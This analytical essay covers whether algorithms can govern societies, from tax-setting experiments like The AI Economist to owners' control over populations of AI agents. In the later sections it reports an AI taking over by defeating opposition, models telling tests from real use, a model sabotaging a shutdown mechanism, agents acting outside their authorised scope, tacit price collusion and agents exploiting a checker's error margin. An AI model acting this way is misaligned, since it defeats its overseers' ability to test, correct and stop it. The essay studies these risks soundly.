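I stands for intelligence, K for knowledge and C for control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with no control has no impact, however intelligent it is, while one with complete control but no intelligence or knowledge still has an impact of 1, out of a maximum of 3. To support the last term, Luuk says that leaders of ordinary ability who inherited autocratic states have repeatedly caused enormous harm, but he names no examples. He doesn't intend the formula as a precise law.

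Twentieth-century history largely supports his claim about harm. Mao knew little about farming or steel, yet his policies caused a vast famine. In Cambodia, Pol Pot's government emptied the cities in 1975 and ordered farmers to produce three tonnes of rice per hectare, roughly three times the usual yield. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died in under four years, out of a population of about 8 million.

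But neither leader got the result he ordered. The Great Leap Forward failed to make China an industrial power within a few years, and Cambodia never came near its rice target. The formula measures the size of an agent's impact, so a famine would score as highly as a record harvest. A ruler needs much less knowledge to wreck something than to make it work. A city can close a bridge without knowing anything about the drivers who use it, but to get 500 cars across each morning, the city has to learn how drivers respond to tolls.

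Both men had also spent decades in revolutionary politics and knew whom to trust, whom to frighten and when to strike. Luuk defines control as the set of actions an agent can carry out, so the formula presupposes this political knowledge. The Soviet plotters of 1991 had inherited an autocratic state apparatus, as in Luuk's claim, and lost it in three days because they misjudged who would obey. A ruler with fully obedient machines would need less of this knowledge, so an ignorant ruler's hold on power could be more secure than ever before.

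Holding power over a society and producing a chosen result in it are therefore different abilities, and AI may help more with the first. Drago and Laine (2025) say in a footnote to *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* that an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well, as many governments hold territory that they badly mismanage. They argue that to plan a whole society, an AI would need a camera on every corner and a microphone on every person, and would meet resistance from the people it watched. To keep power, it would only need to detect and defeat organised opposition.

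Some results need no cooperation from the public once machines do the work. A ruler with enough robots could build dams or data centres wherever he liked. Cooperation still matters when the ruler wants people themselves to do something. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator, banned most abortions because he wanted a larger population. The average number of children per woman jumped from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year. It then fell for most of the next two decades, to around two, as people found illegal abortions and other ways round the law, although Ceaușescu remained firmly in power and the state even sent doctors into workplaces to look for pregnancies. An AI with access to everyone's medical records and messages might have prevented much of this evasion and kept the birth rate higher. It would have had more trouble making parents want the children, and by 1989 more than 100,000 Romanian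 children were living in state institutions.

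## How well have algorithms set the rules for a society in experiments?

Researchers have built small artificial societies in which a learning algorithm can try one policy after another and keep what works. Ceaușescu had no such way to test his abortion ban before imposing it on Romania. Nearly all of the algorithms in these experiments govern rather than rule, by setting taxes, subsidies or a formula for sharing money.

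### The AI Economist

The best-known early experiment dealt with income tax. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually does more of what brought higher rewards. Its main simulation has four or ten workers, each controlled by its own neural network. They collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses, which earn coins. Some workers earn far more per house than others, so the more skilled learn to specialise in building and the rest sell them materials. Another neural network, the planner, sets the tax rates, and the revenue is shared equally among all the workers. The planner has data on the trades but not on each worker's skill.

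Training repeats a loop with two levels, one for the workers and one for the planner:

1. At the start of a tax year, the planner announces a rate for each of seven income brackets.
2. The workers spend the year, which lasts 100 steps, gathering, trading and building. Each worker's reward rises with the money it has after tax and falls with the effort it spends.
3. The simulator collects the taxes, shares them out and measures how much social welfare has changed. This change is the planner's reward.
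4. After ten tax years the game ends. The workers and the planner adjust their strategies in the light of their rewards, and a new game begins.

This loop is unstable, because the best strategy at each level depends on the other. If the planner raises taxes before the workers have learned how to respond, the results are a misleading guide to the effects of high taxes. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers before the planner. They started with work that required little effort, gradually increased the effort, and then exposed the workers to random tax rates until they could respond sensibly to almost any schedule.

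Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. According to the formula, the best tax rate on an extra coin earned at income z is

T′(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value the government puts on giving another coin to people who earn more than z, compared with giving it to the average person. The number a is larger when very high incomes are rarer. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly incomes respond to tax. If e is 0.5, people who keep 1% less of each extra coin earn 0.5% less.

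In a simple economy of 100 workers who choose only how much to work, the formula's assumptions hold. The planner arrived at almost the same tax rates as the formula, and the same welfare. It had not been given the formula, so the match is evidence that the method works.

In the economy with trade, the planner beat the formula by 8% with four workers and by 2% with ten when the goal was the workers' total well-being, with more weight on the poor. When the goal was equality multiplied by productivity, the margins were 12% and 8.6%. The planner also did better than a version of the United States federal tax and an economy with no tax. The highest rates in its best-studied schedule fell on middle incomes, so the tax looked neither progressive nor regressive.

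The comparison was fair to Saez because Zheng and colleagues tried many values of e in his formula and kept the best one. That value was about 3, whereas the usual statistical estimate from the workers' behaviour was 0.87. If G is 0 and a is 1.5, the formula gives a rate of 43% when e is 0.87, but only 18% when e is 3.

The estimate was too low largely because the workers depend on one another. A higher tax on large incomes led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone. Their price fell, so the poorest workers earned less even though the tax did not apply to them. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect other people's incomes. The planner did not need this assumption because it learned from what happened to everyone.

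### How the workers gamed the tax

*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the study, describes how the workers also lowered their taxes by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose a tax takes 40% of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% of anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins in tax. If she earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second, she pays only 50.

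This trick works when tax rates fall as income rises, as they did for high incomes under both the planner's schedule and Saez's. Zheng and colleagues did not see it under the American schedule, where rates rise with income and a worker with uneven earnings pays more. The planner still achieved the highest welfare, because it had learned its rates while workers were already gaming them.

But the workers could take only the actions that the simulator allowed, so they could not hide income, emigrate, hire an accountant or campaign for a different planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that the ranking of the tax systems depends on workers having no other ways to respond. Zheng and colleagues claim that their method escapes Lucas's criticism because the workers adapt to each policy, but this holds only for the adaptations they modelled. They also warn that their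 results are not ready for use as real policy.

### Rules that people voted for

Real people can respond in ways a programmer did not think of. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) therefore tested an algorithm's rules on thousands of human players, who could earn money. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, also let the players judge the result. The algorithm's goal was to design a rule that would win a majority vote.

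Four people play the game. In each of ten rounds, one player receives ten coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount. In the equal version, all four receive ten. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

Suppose the rich player puts in five of her ten coins, and the other three players each put in all four of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table shows how three standard rules would divide the fund, and how the algorithm's rule did in votes against each.

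| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the algorithm's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| By the number of coins each player put in | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| By the share of their own coins each player put in | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

Each of these rules has a weakness. Under equal division, a player who puts in a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so players learn to let others contribute. Dividing by coins put in removes that problem but preserves the initial inequality. Dividing by share gives poorer players more, but the rich player loses by taking part. She gets back 3.9 coins for five and would get back only 8.8 for all ten.

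To find better rules, Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. An algorithm then tried out rules on these virtual players and learned which ones they voted for. The researchers tested the resulting rules on new people, added those games to their data, and repeated the process.

The rule that emerged mostly pays players by the share of their coins they put in, but gives almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. It beat all three standard rules overall. Its weakest result was in the most unequal versions of the game, where it won 47.4% of the votes against division by share, too close to half to show which rule people preferred.

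The voting procedure also used mechanism design to ensure that nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. Players chose between two rules, and each rule's chance of governing the final rounds equalled its share of the votes.

Koster and colleagues then trained a second algorithm on purely rational virtual players, which learned to earn as much as possible. To win votes, this algorithm favoured the three poorer players over the rich one. When real people played under its rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. The rule based on human data won 57.2% of the votes against it, although the two did about equally well when all players started with the same amount. The AI Economist's rules may also work less well with real people, because its simulated workers were likewise trained only to maximise their own reward.

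Human referees also did worse than the algorithm. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 63.3% of players preferred the algorithm's rule. The referees gave poorer players too little in return for contributing most of what they had. However, they had practised far less than the algorithm, and the contest covered only one level of inequality, so the result doesn't show that people could never do as well.

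Koster and colleagues regard their system as a way to develop policies, and they think elected officials should decide whether to use those policies. They reject the idea of "AI government".

### Keeping a common pool alive

In the voting game, players received new coins every round, whatever they had done before. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which players could permanently use up a shared resource, as people can with a fishery or a forest.

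A planner starts with a pool of 200 units and, each round, divides some or all of it among four players. They keep what they like and return the rest, which grows by 40% when it goes back into the pool. The pool can never exceed 200 units. The game ends if the pool runs out, and otherwise lasts 40 rounds, though the players don't know this in advance. The planner tries to maximise the total that the players keep.

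The main experiment had 640 people in 160 groups of four. A quarter of the groups received equal shares of the pool, which usually collapsed because players returned too little. Another quarter received shares in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing once was shut out permanently. A mixture of the two rules kept all four players in until the end in 30% of games.

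The last 40 groups played under a planner that had learned from virtual players, as in the voting study. They kept about two and a half times as much in total as the groups under the proportional rule and shared it far more equally. The planner adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool. It often cut off players who returned little, but soon let them back in.

The planner's lead was smaller on survival. Its games lasted to the end 65% of the time, and all four players were still active in just over half of those, or about 36% of all its games, compared with 30% under the mixed rule.

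Koster and colleagues then studied what the planner did and wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule performed about as well, and players liked it better. This suggests that an algorithm's main contribution may be discovering a good rule, which people can then understand, debate and apply without the algorithm.

### Societies of language models

Collecting thousands of games from human players is slow, so some researchers now simulate the players with language models. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to income tax in *LLM Economist*, with up to 100 simulated workers. Each worker is a copy of a small language model given a short biography based on American census data. One biography describes a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers choose their hours, and another copy of the model sets the tax rates based on a written record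 of past rates and the welfare that followed.

With the seven American tax brackets, the planner achieved 93% more social welfare than the actual federal rates of 2024. Karten and colleagues divided each worker's well-being by her income when they added up welfare, so the poor counted for much more than the rich. The 93% figure depends on this measure, which Congress did not write the federal tax code to maximise.

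Saez's method provides a harder test. Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that the planner improves on it, but their own results show the reverse. A schedule based on Saez's approach reached 114% above the federal rates, and a second test with three brackets also put Saez ahead. (His method did have help, because the search for his schedules started from the planner's solution.)

The planner also did better when it changed the rates less often. When it changed them every eight steps, it achieved only 62% of the best possible welfare, because the workers had no time to adjust. With 128 steps between changes it achieved 90%, and waiting longer brought no further gain. A government that revised its taxes every month based on the previous month's results could make the same mistake, however fast its computers were.

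In another version, the workers could vote the planner out. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when voters happened to choose a good tax policy and fell gradually under a poor one.

A language model playing an entrepreneur may behave the way people write about entrepreneurs, not necessarily the way entrepreneurs behave. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) tried to make their simulated households more realistic by training them on American spending and employment records. A language model acts as the government. It proposes several tax or pension policies, runs each through the simulated economy, and picks the one with the best result. Mi and colleagues compared this method with having the same model choose without the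 simulation.

The outcome depended on the goal they gave it:

| Goal | What the planner did | Result compared with choosing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP through taxes | Mostly lowered income tax | GDP 8.9% higher, hours worked 13.3% higher |
| Raise welfare through taxes | Raised income tax, especially on high incomes | Welfare 34.4% higher, GDP 11.1% lower |
| Build up the pension fund | Nearly doubled contributions | Fund 87.1% larger, GDP 2.5% lower |

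These gains probably overstate the planner's ability, because it was trained and tested in the same simulated economy. If the simulation is wrong about how people respond to taxes, the planner will exploit the error. The simulated households matched the overall distribution of real spending very well, and forecasts of national output for 2024 came within 0.8% of the true figure. But the model was poor at predicting how individuals change their working hours. Its typical error was 94% as large as the error from guessing the average change for everybody. This matters because the predicted rise in GDP came mainly from people working longer hours.

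Other recent projects give algorithms narrower jobs. In *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026), a language model sets price and carbon limits for a local electricity market a few times a day and decides who gets subsidies. Programs trained to trade then operate within those limits. *PolicySim* (2026) tests ways a social media platform could intervene among simulated users, using an algorithm that learns which interventions work.

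*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) uses persuasion instead of rules. A language model observes a network of simulated agents and writes messages for particular groups to make them cooperate. Such a system could reach its goal in ways nobody meant to allow, so the paper adds a filter that restricts which messages the agents receive and how strongly they affect the agents.

### A contest the planner could hardly lose

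Most of these planners leave production to the workers. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner that sets production quantities itself, as Gosplan did, with two simulated markets. The economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms. A "loss" score combines eleven kinds of failure, such as shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution, and a lower score is better. In ten test economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 and 0.31 for the two markets.

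The planner won in every economy and with every set of weights on the eleven failures. It also won in five further economies that Fernández Salguero set up as hard cases, using a search program to look for the conditions most likely to make it lose. These results alone do not settle the socialist calculation debate in favour of planning.

Fernández Salguero then criticised his own result. The planner receives a complete table showing how much each sector needs from every other, which is the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought no central authority could have. It also sees demand with an error of only about 3%. The firms don't use the table, but this also spares them from having to buy materials, so the design favours them in that respect.

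The market has a more basic handicap, which is that the program assigns each firm to a sector at random, so some sectors get several firms and others none. The chance that all 140 firms miss a given sector is (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 39%, so about 59 of the 150 sectors should be empty. In a representative economy, 61 were empty (40.7%). In a real market, shortages and high prices would give people a reason to start firms in the empty sectors, but the program does not let new firms enter.

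The scoring also helps the planner, because rights violations are one of the eleven failures and the program sets the planner's violations to zero whatever the planner does. The planner follows a rule that protects supplies of essential goods, while the market has no equivalent, such as emergency reserves. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet and the better market left 67% unmet. This difference may be due more to the emergency rule than to planning.

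Fernández Salguero generated another hundred economies, and the planner won in all of them because each gave it the same advantages. Running more such tests does not correct this bias. To make the contest fair, he recommends giving the planner and firms the same production needs, letting firms enter empty sectors, and basing the score for rights on what each side does.

### What carries over to real societies

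Fernández Salguero separates four levels of evidence: whether the program calculates correctly, whether it compares the alternatives fairly within its simulated world, whether that world matches real data, and whether the result would survive real politics, law and evasion. His benchmark meets the first level and only part of the second. The AI Economist made a fairer comparison but used an invented economy. Mi and colleagues matched some real data, though not the responses that mattered most to their tax results. Koster and colleagues observed real people in their two studies, but in groups of four playing for small sums. None of these experiments has reached the fourth level.

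An imperfect simulation of the economy can still help a government. For example, simulated workers might learn to lower their tax bills by earning unevenly, which would reveal the loophole before the tax becomes law. The gain from using human data also seems likely to hold outside the laboratory, since people there aren't purely rational either. Predictions of exactly how much a policy would raise welfare deserve much less trust.

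The algorithms depended on being able to start over after bad policies. The AI Economist's planner learned from about a billion training samples and could ruin its simulated society many times before finding a good policy. A government that sets taxes once a year gets one result a year, from people who remember the previous policies. It has to do most of its learning in a model, so its policies can only be as good as the model's predictions of how people respond.

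Even with a better algorithm, someone would have to choose the goal. In the AI Economist's simulated economy, Saez's tax always beat the American one when the goal was well-being weighted towards the poor, but often lost to it when the goal was equality multiplied by productivity. Democratic AI let the players judge the rules, but the researchers had decided to choose between them by majority vote, which they acknowledge could allow a majority to exploit a minority. In a real society, people would fight over the goal and over who sets it.

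Most of the experiments also tested only whether an algorithm could do better than other rules, which is easier than steering a society. The common pool experiment comes closest to testing steering, because players could keep earning only while the pool lasted. Although the planner controlled the whole pool, saw every payment and dealt with only four people, the pool still ran out early in 35% of the planner's games.

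## Can the owner of a society of AI agents rule it?

A company that runs a thousand AI agents has powers over them that no government has had over its citizens. It writes their instructions and can retrain them if they behave badly. It can copy them, read records of what they did, return them to an earlier state, or switch them off. These powers would remove several obstacles that human rulers faced.

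Suppose an AI agent had managed the Soviet factory that could make 110 tractors but made 105 to keep next year's target down. The owner could have made a hundred copies of the agent, put each in charge of a simulated factory with different targets and bonuses, and seen which targets and bonuses led the copies to make more tractors. The owner could then have deleted the copies, so that no manager learned that making more tractors one year raises the target for the next.

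In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that the limits on company growth seem to come from human nature. People can tell one another only so much, and most would rather not work, so firms need supervisors. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a developer could in principle design them not to shirk. A company of agents might therefore suffer much less control loss than a ministry.

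But each of the owner's powers has weaknesses. A test reveals little if the agent recognises it as a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could already distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, whereas Hadfield and Koh assumed that agents would be unable to do so for the foreseeable future. Training can also change more than the owner intended. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user who had trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. They also report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off. These were artificial tests of models that are now old, but they show that an owner has to check whether the off switch works.

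Instructions have a different weakness, which is that the more useful an agent is, the less its owner rules it in the strict sense of telling it what to do. Hadfield and Koh give the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The owner who gives this order leaves the choice of products, prices and suppliers to the agent. An owner who specified them all would be doing most of the agent's work.

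### More agents than anyone can watch

If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute, they take 60,000 actions an hour. A person who needs 30 seconds to check an action can check 120 an hour, so the owner would need 500 people to check everything. The owner could use other AI systems as checkers, but these may miss the same errors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

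Copying an agent also copies its mistakes. A thousand clerks make different errors, which partly cancel out, but a thousand copies of one agent may all make the same error at once, perhaps too fast for anyone to step in. Hadfield and Koh mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that cut the value of shares by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

Orders can also go wrong even when every agent is trying to obey. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company's chatbot to book a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without saying where the contractor lives. The booking agent usually deals with executives, so it books a business-class seat from the city where the head office is. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, poor coordination of this kind caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent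 systems. A standard form with a box for the departure airport would have prevented the mistake, so this problem is easier to fix than disobedience.

The agents' reasoning is harder to check. An owner can inspect the hundreds of billions of numbers in a language model, but researchers can explain only a small part of what these do. Hadfield and Koh conclude that even if agents pursue a goal efficiently, nobody can be sure what the goal is. The agents' messages to one another are easier to read, though Reid and colleagues warn that these can drift into forms people don't understand.

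An owner with full legal and technical authority may therefore learn too late what its agents are doing. OpenAI and outside investigators reported in August 2026 that hundreds of the company's agents had acted together outside their authorised scope in July, and that OpenAI did not discover they were responsible for about a week.

### Conventions that nobody ordered

A group of agents can develop habits that none of its members has alone. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed this with a game in which they repeatedly paired 24 copies of a language model at random. Each agent chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see its own last five games, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

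The experiment used four models, with 20 to 40 runs for each. Groups of every model came to agree on a single letter, and three of the four models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. No agent had the job of bringing the group to agreement or earned anything extra for doing so.

The groups also favoured some letters over others, even when the individual agents did not. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of their first games, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The preference appeared only after they had played twice. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas the two rates would have been equal if agents had treated the letters equally.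 By the third game, agents chose M about 56% of the time overall. The preference then grew over later games, because agents met M more often and succeeded with it more often.

An owner who tested each agent separately would have found no bias, but the owner could also test a whole group, which is easy to do with copies. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction sometimes strengthened the language models' biases, sometimes created new ones and sometimes overrode the models' preferences. Above a certain group size, however, a mathematical model could predict where the groups would end up, which offers an owner some encouragement.

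Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter, to see how many it took to change an established convention. In comparable experiments with people, about 25% of the group was enough. For AI agents, the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% came from groups of 48, so one such agent could convert the rest. An owner could easily change a convention this way without giving the other agents new orders, but so could an intruder.

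Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They argue that the program has a built-in rule that favours the last letter on which an agent matched. They also suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of such games. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Many also predicted that the players would eventually agree.

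*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answers that, from each model's point of view, the game had only one other player. If each pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters, and the group would not have agreed. The reply adds that memorised strategy does not explain why groups preferred M or why they abandoned a successful convention when a minority pushed them. It is convincing on these last two points, though training data may well have helped the groups to agree. The source of these habits makes little difference to an owner, who ordered none of them.

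A shared preference for the letter M is harmless, but groups may also settle on opinions that their members would reject alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes this risk using a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds opinion B to 1 if everyone holds opinion A. In a standard version of the model, the chance that an agent chooses A is

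P = ½[1 + tanh(βm + h)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the majority's pull, and h is the agent's own leaning. If β is 1.5 and h is −0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 45% of the time. But if 90% of the group already holds A, m is 0.8 and the agent chooses A 90% of the time. The group then stays at 90%, although each member leans slightly toward B.

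*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports tests of three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the majority influenced agents about as much as in smaller ones or more, and the agents' own leanings tended to matter less. An owner who has made each agent safe on its own therefore can't assume that a large group of them will be safe.

### Prices that nobody agreed

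Agents can also learn to keep prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two petrol stations each earn £100 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns £150 that day, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn £60 a day until prices recover. The first station gains £50 and then loses £40 a day, so it loses money overall if the retaliation lasts two days or more. Two pricing programs can learn by trial and error that undercutting each other is unprofitable.

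Emilio Calvano and colleagues observed such behaviour in simulations published in 2020. Their programs started with no knowledge of the market and never communicated, but they learned to charge more than firms would if they were competing. They punished price cuts for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. Sara Fish and colleagues later found that language models also set high prices on their own, and that innocent-looking changes to the wording of their instructions could substantially affect those prices.

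Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose at stations that had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted the software. The economists had to infer from price patterns which stations used it. This evidence is therefore less direct than the simulations, but it comes from a real market.

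It is less clear why the programs collude. One explanation, which Hadfield and Koh report, is that the programs stop experimenting too early to discover that a lower price might be more profitable. Forcing them to explore brought prices closer to the competitive level. A single owner could make that change, or reward all its agents for the company's total profit. Rival petrol companies have no common owner to do this, and each benefits from the high prices.

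### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents only. Within days its agents had apparently founded a religion, debated their own consciousness and written manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this the agents had done by themselves.

The agents' software woke them at regular intervals, usually every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should not. Li measured how irregular an agent's posting was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3.

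Li's data covered 14 days and 55,932 agents, 9,838 of which had posted at least five times. Only 15.3% of these scored below 0.5, which suggests they ran by themselves. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human involvement, and the rest were unclear. Li traced six of the site's most famous episodes, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Irregular timing is only indirect evidence that a person is controlling an agent, since technical faults can also cause it. A security breach provided a check. It closed the site for about 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents in again. About 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened had irregular timing, a much larger share than in the data as a whole. One would expect this if people were controlling those agents.

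Other researchers found more signs of a society. In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of their communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports many of the statistical patterns seen in human online communities. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site was only a thin imitation of human forums, without sustained exchanges. Li's data support this doubt, since 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. The norms that Feng and colleagues observed may also have come partly from the people behind the agents.

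Even the number of participants is uncertain. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents and no human participants. But Li cites security researchers who found that 1.5 million claimed agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and journalists who found that people could post as any agent.

Moltbook's operators could close the site and force everyone to log in again. Four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, but their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the operators intervened. The operators couldn't tell which posts came from agents and which from people, though, and they couldn't retrain anybody's agent. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). The purchase did not give Meta the agents, which belonged to their users.

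### When ownership divides

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by how far the agents are under a common authority. An insurer that uses its own agents to process claims controls all of them. If it sends an agent to a marketplace that other companies also use, it controls only its own agent, and all the companies depend on shared rules. On the open internet, its agent may meet others whose owners haven't agreed to any shared rules.

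| Setting | Agents the company can command | What restrains the others |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | All of them | No others are present |
| Several organisations with a common framework | Its own | Rules that all have accepted |
| Open internet | Its own | Standards that their owners choose to adopt, if any |

An owner loses its most distinctive powers when it deals with agents that belong to others. The insurer can't copy a repair firm's agent to find out the lowest price it would accept, or reset it after a failed negotiation. It has to bargain with an agent that has private information and a reason to hide it. Nobody can command all the agents in this setting, so they are governed by rules instead. A marketplace can exclude an agent that breaks the rules, but usually can't rewrite it.

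A company can move into the second or third setting without meaning to. Reid and colleagues point out that a service designed for human customers changes when a customer sends an AI agent instead. The company then no longer controls every agent in the system, though it still owns the ones it installed.

Some engineers think that commanding agents works badly even when they have a single owner. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, argues that nothing outside an autonomous agent can completely determine what it does. An order has an effect only if the receiver accepts it. This claim is too strong for agents that the owner can retrain, because the owner can change how they respond to orders. The claim applies much better to agents that belong to other people.

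Burgess's practical experience also supports his view. He created CFEngine, a program that companies have used since 1993 to manage large numbers of computers. An agent on each computer compares the machine with a general policy and corrects any differences without waiting for central instructions. The owners could legally and technically have commanded every machine, but many preferred to write a policy. In the terms used here, they governed their own property. They did without detailed orders but still controlled the goal, because they chose the policy and could change it.

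### Institutions for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed designing markets for AI agents instead of letting them grow unplanned. They call such a market a sandbox economy. An important choice is how easily money and goods can pass between it and the human economy. A sealed market would keep a crash among agents from spreading to people, but its agents couldn't buy a real train ticket. Tomašev and colleagues expect that without deliberate design, agent markets will be very open to the human economy.

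They suggest auctions to divide scarce resources among agents. If every user's agent started with the same budget, rich users' agents couldn't outbid the others just because their owners had more money. They also discuss "mission economies", which use market incentives to steer agents towards a shared public goal.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a second 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues, applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI might first appear as a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, whereas most safety research assumes it will be a single system. In such a group, no single agent would be dangerous enough to alarm someone who tested it alone. They propose making the market itself safer through auditable records, reputations that agents can lose, and human oversight. Both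 papers offer designs but give no evidence from a working agent economy.

To penalize an agent's actions, a court needs someone to hold liable or assets to seize. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the law could require every agent to have a registered human or company behind it, who would answer for what it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and agents with very general instructions will take many such actions. Alternatively, an agent could be a legal person, like a company, with its own assets that a court could seize.

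*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes relying less on penalties in buildings and cities where agents represent landlords, tenants, energy suppliers and others with conflicting interests. Ghoroghi defines a constitution as a set of rules that binds every agent, regardless of who built the agent. It controls how ordinary rules can change, and is itself harder to change. A separate system checks each proposed action and can block it, an example of what King calls regimentation.

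Ghoroghi illustrates this with an invented office building on a summer afternoon. The electricity grid's agent offers to pay for a reduction of 120 kilowatts between two and four o'clock. Because a larger reduction earns more, the building operator's agent proposes to save 150 kilowatts by letting the cooling water become three degrees warmer. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26°C, and the tenants' agent may relax it by one degree. A constitutional rule sets an absolute limit of 28°C to protect people who are not represented in the negotiation. Changing that limit requires notice, the consent of every group and a human signature.

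The checking system predicts that the top floor would reach 27.5°C, give or take one degree. It uses the worst case, 28.5°C, and blocks the action. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building beforehand and raise the water temperature by only two degrees. The worst case is now 27.9°C and the new proposal saves the 120 kilowatts that the grid needed, so the plan goes ahead. The exchange takes less than a minute.

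The agents in this example choose their own plans, but the checking system can veto any of them, which makes it a powerful central authority. Ghoroghi acknowledges that it can be wrong. A faulty sensor could make it block a safe plan or allow a dangerous one, and agents that know its margin of error may learn to exploit it. Ghoroghi therefore wants outside audits, appeals to human judges and compensation for wrongful refusals. Nobody has tested whether the scheme would work with the thousands of simultaneous decisions that a city district would produce. It is also easier to forbid a temperature of 28.5°C, which a sensor can measure, than to forbid collusion.

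### Would identical copies need any of this?

If a single AI system had the right goals and did all the work, most of these institutions would be unnecessary. The same might be true of a million copies of it. They would have no reason to lie to one another about costs, hide their capacity or fight over resources, so they wouldn't need auctions or courts. Lee and colleagues call such a population a "coordinated hive-mind", not a society.

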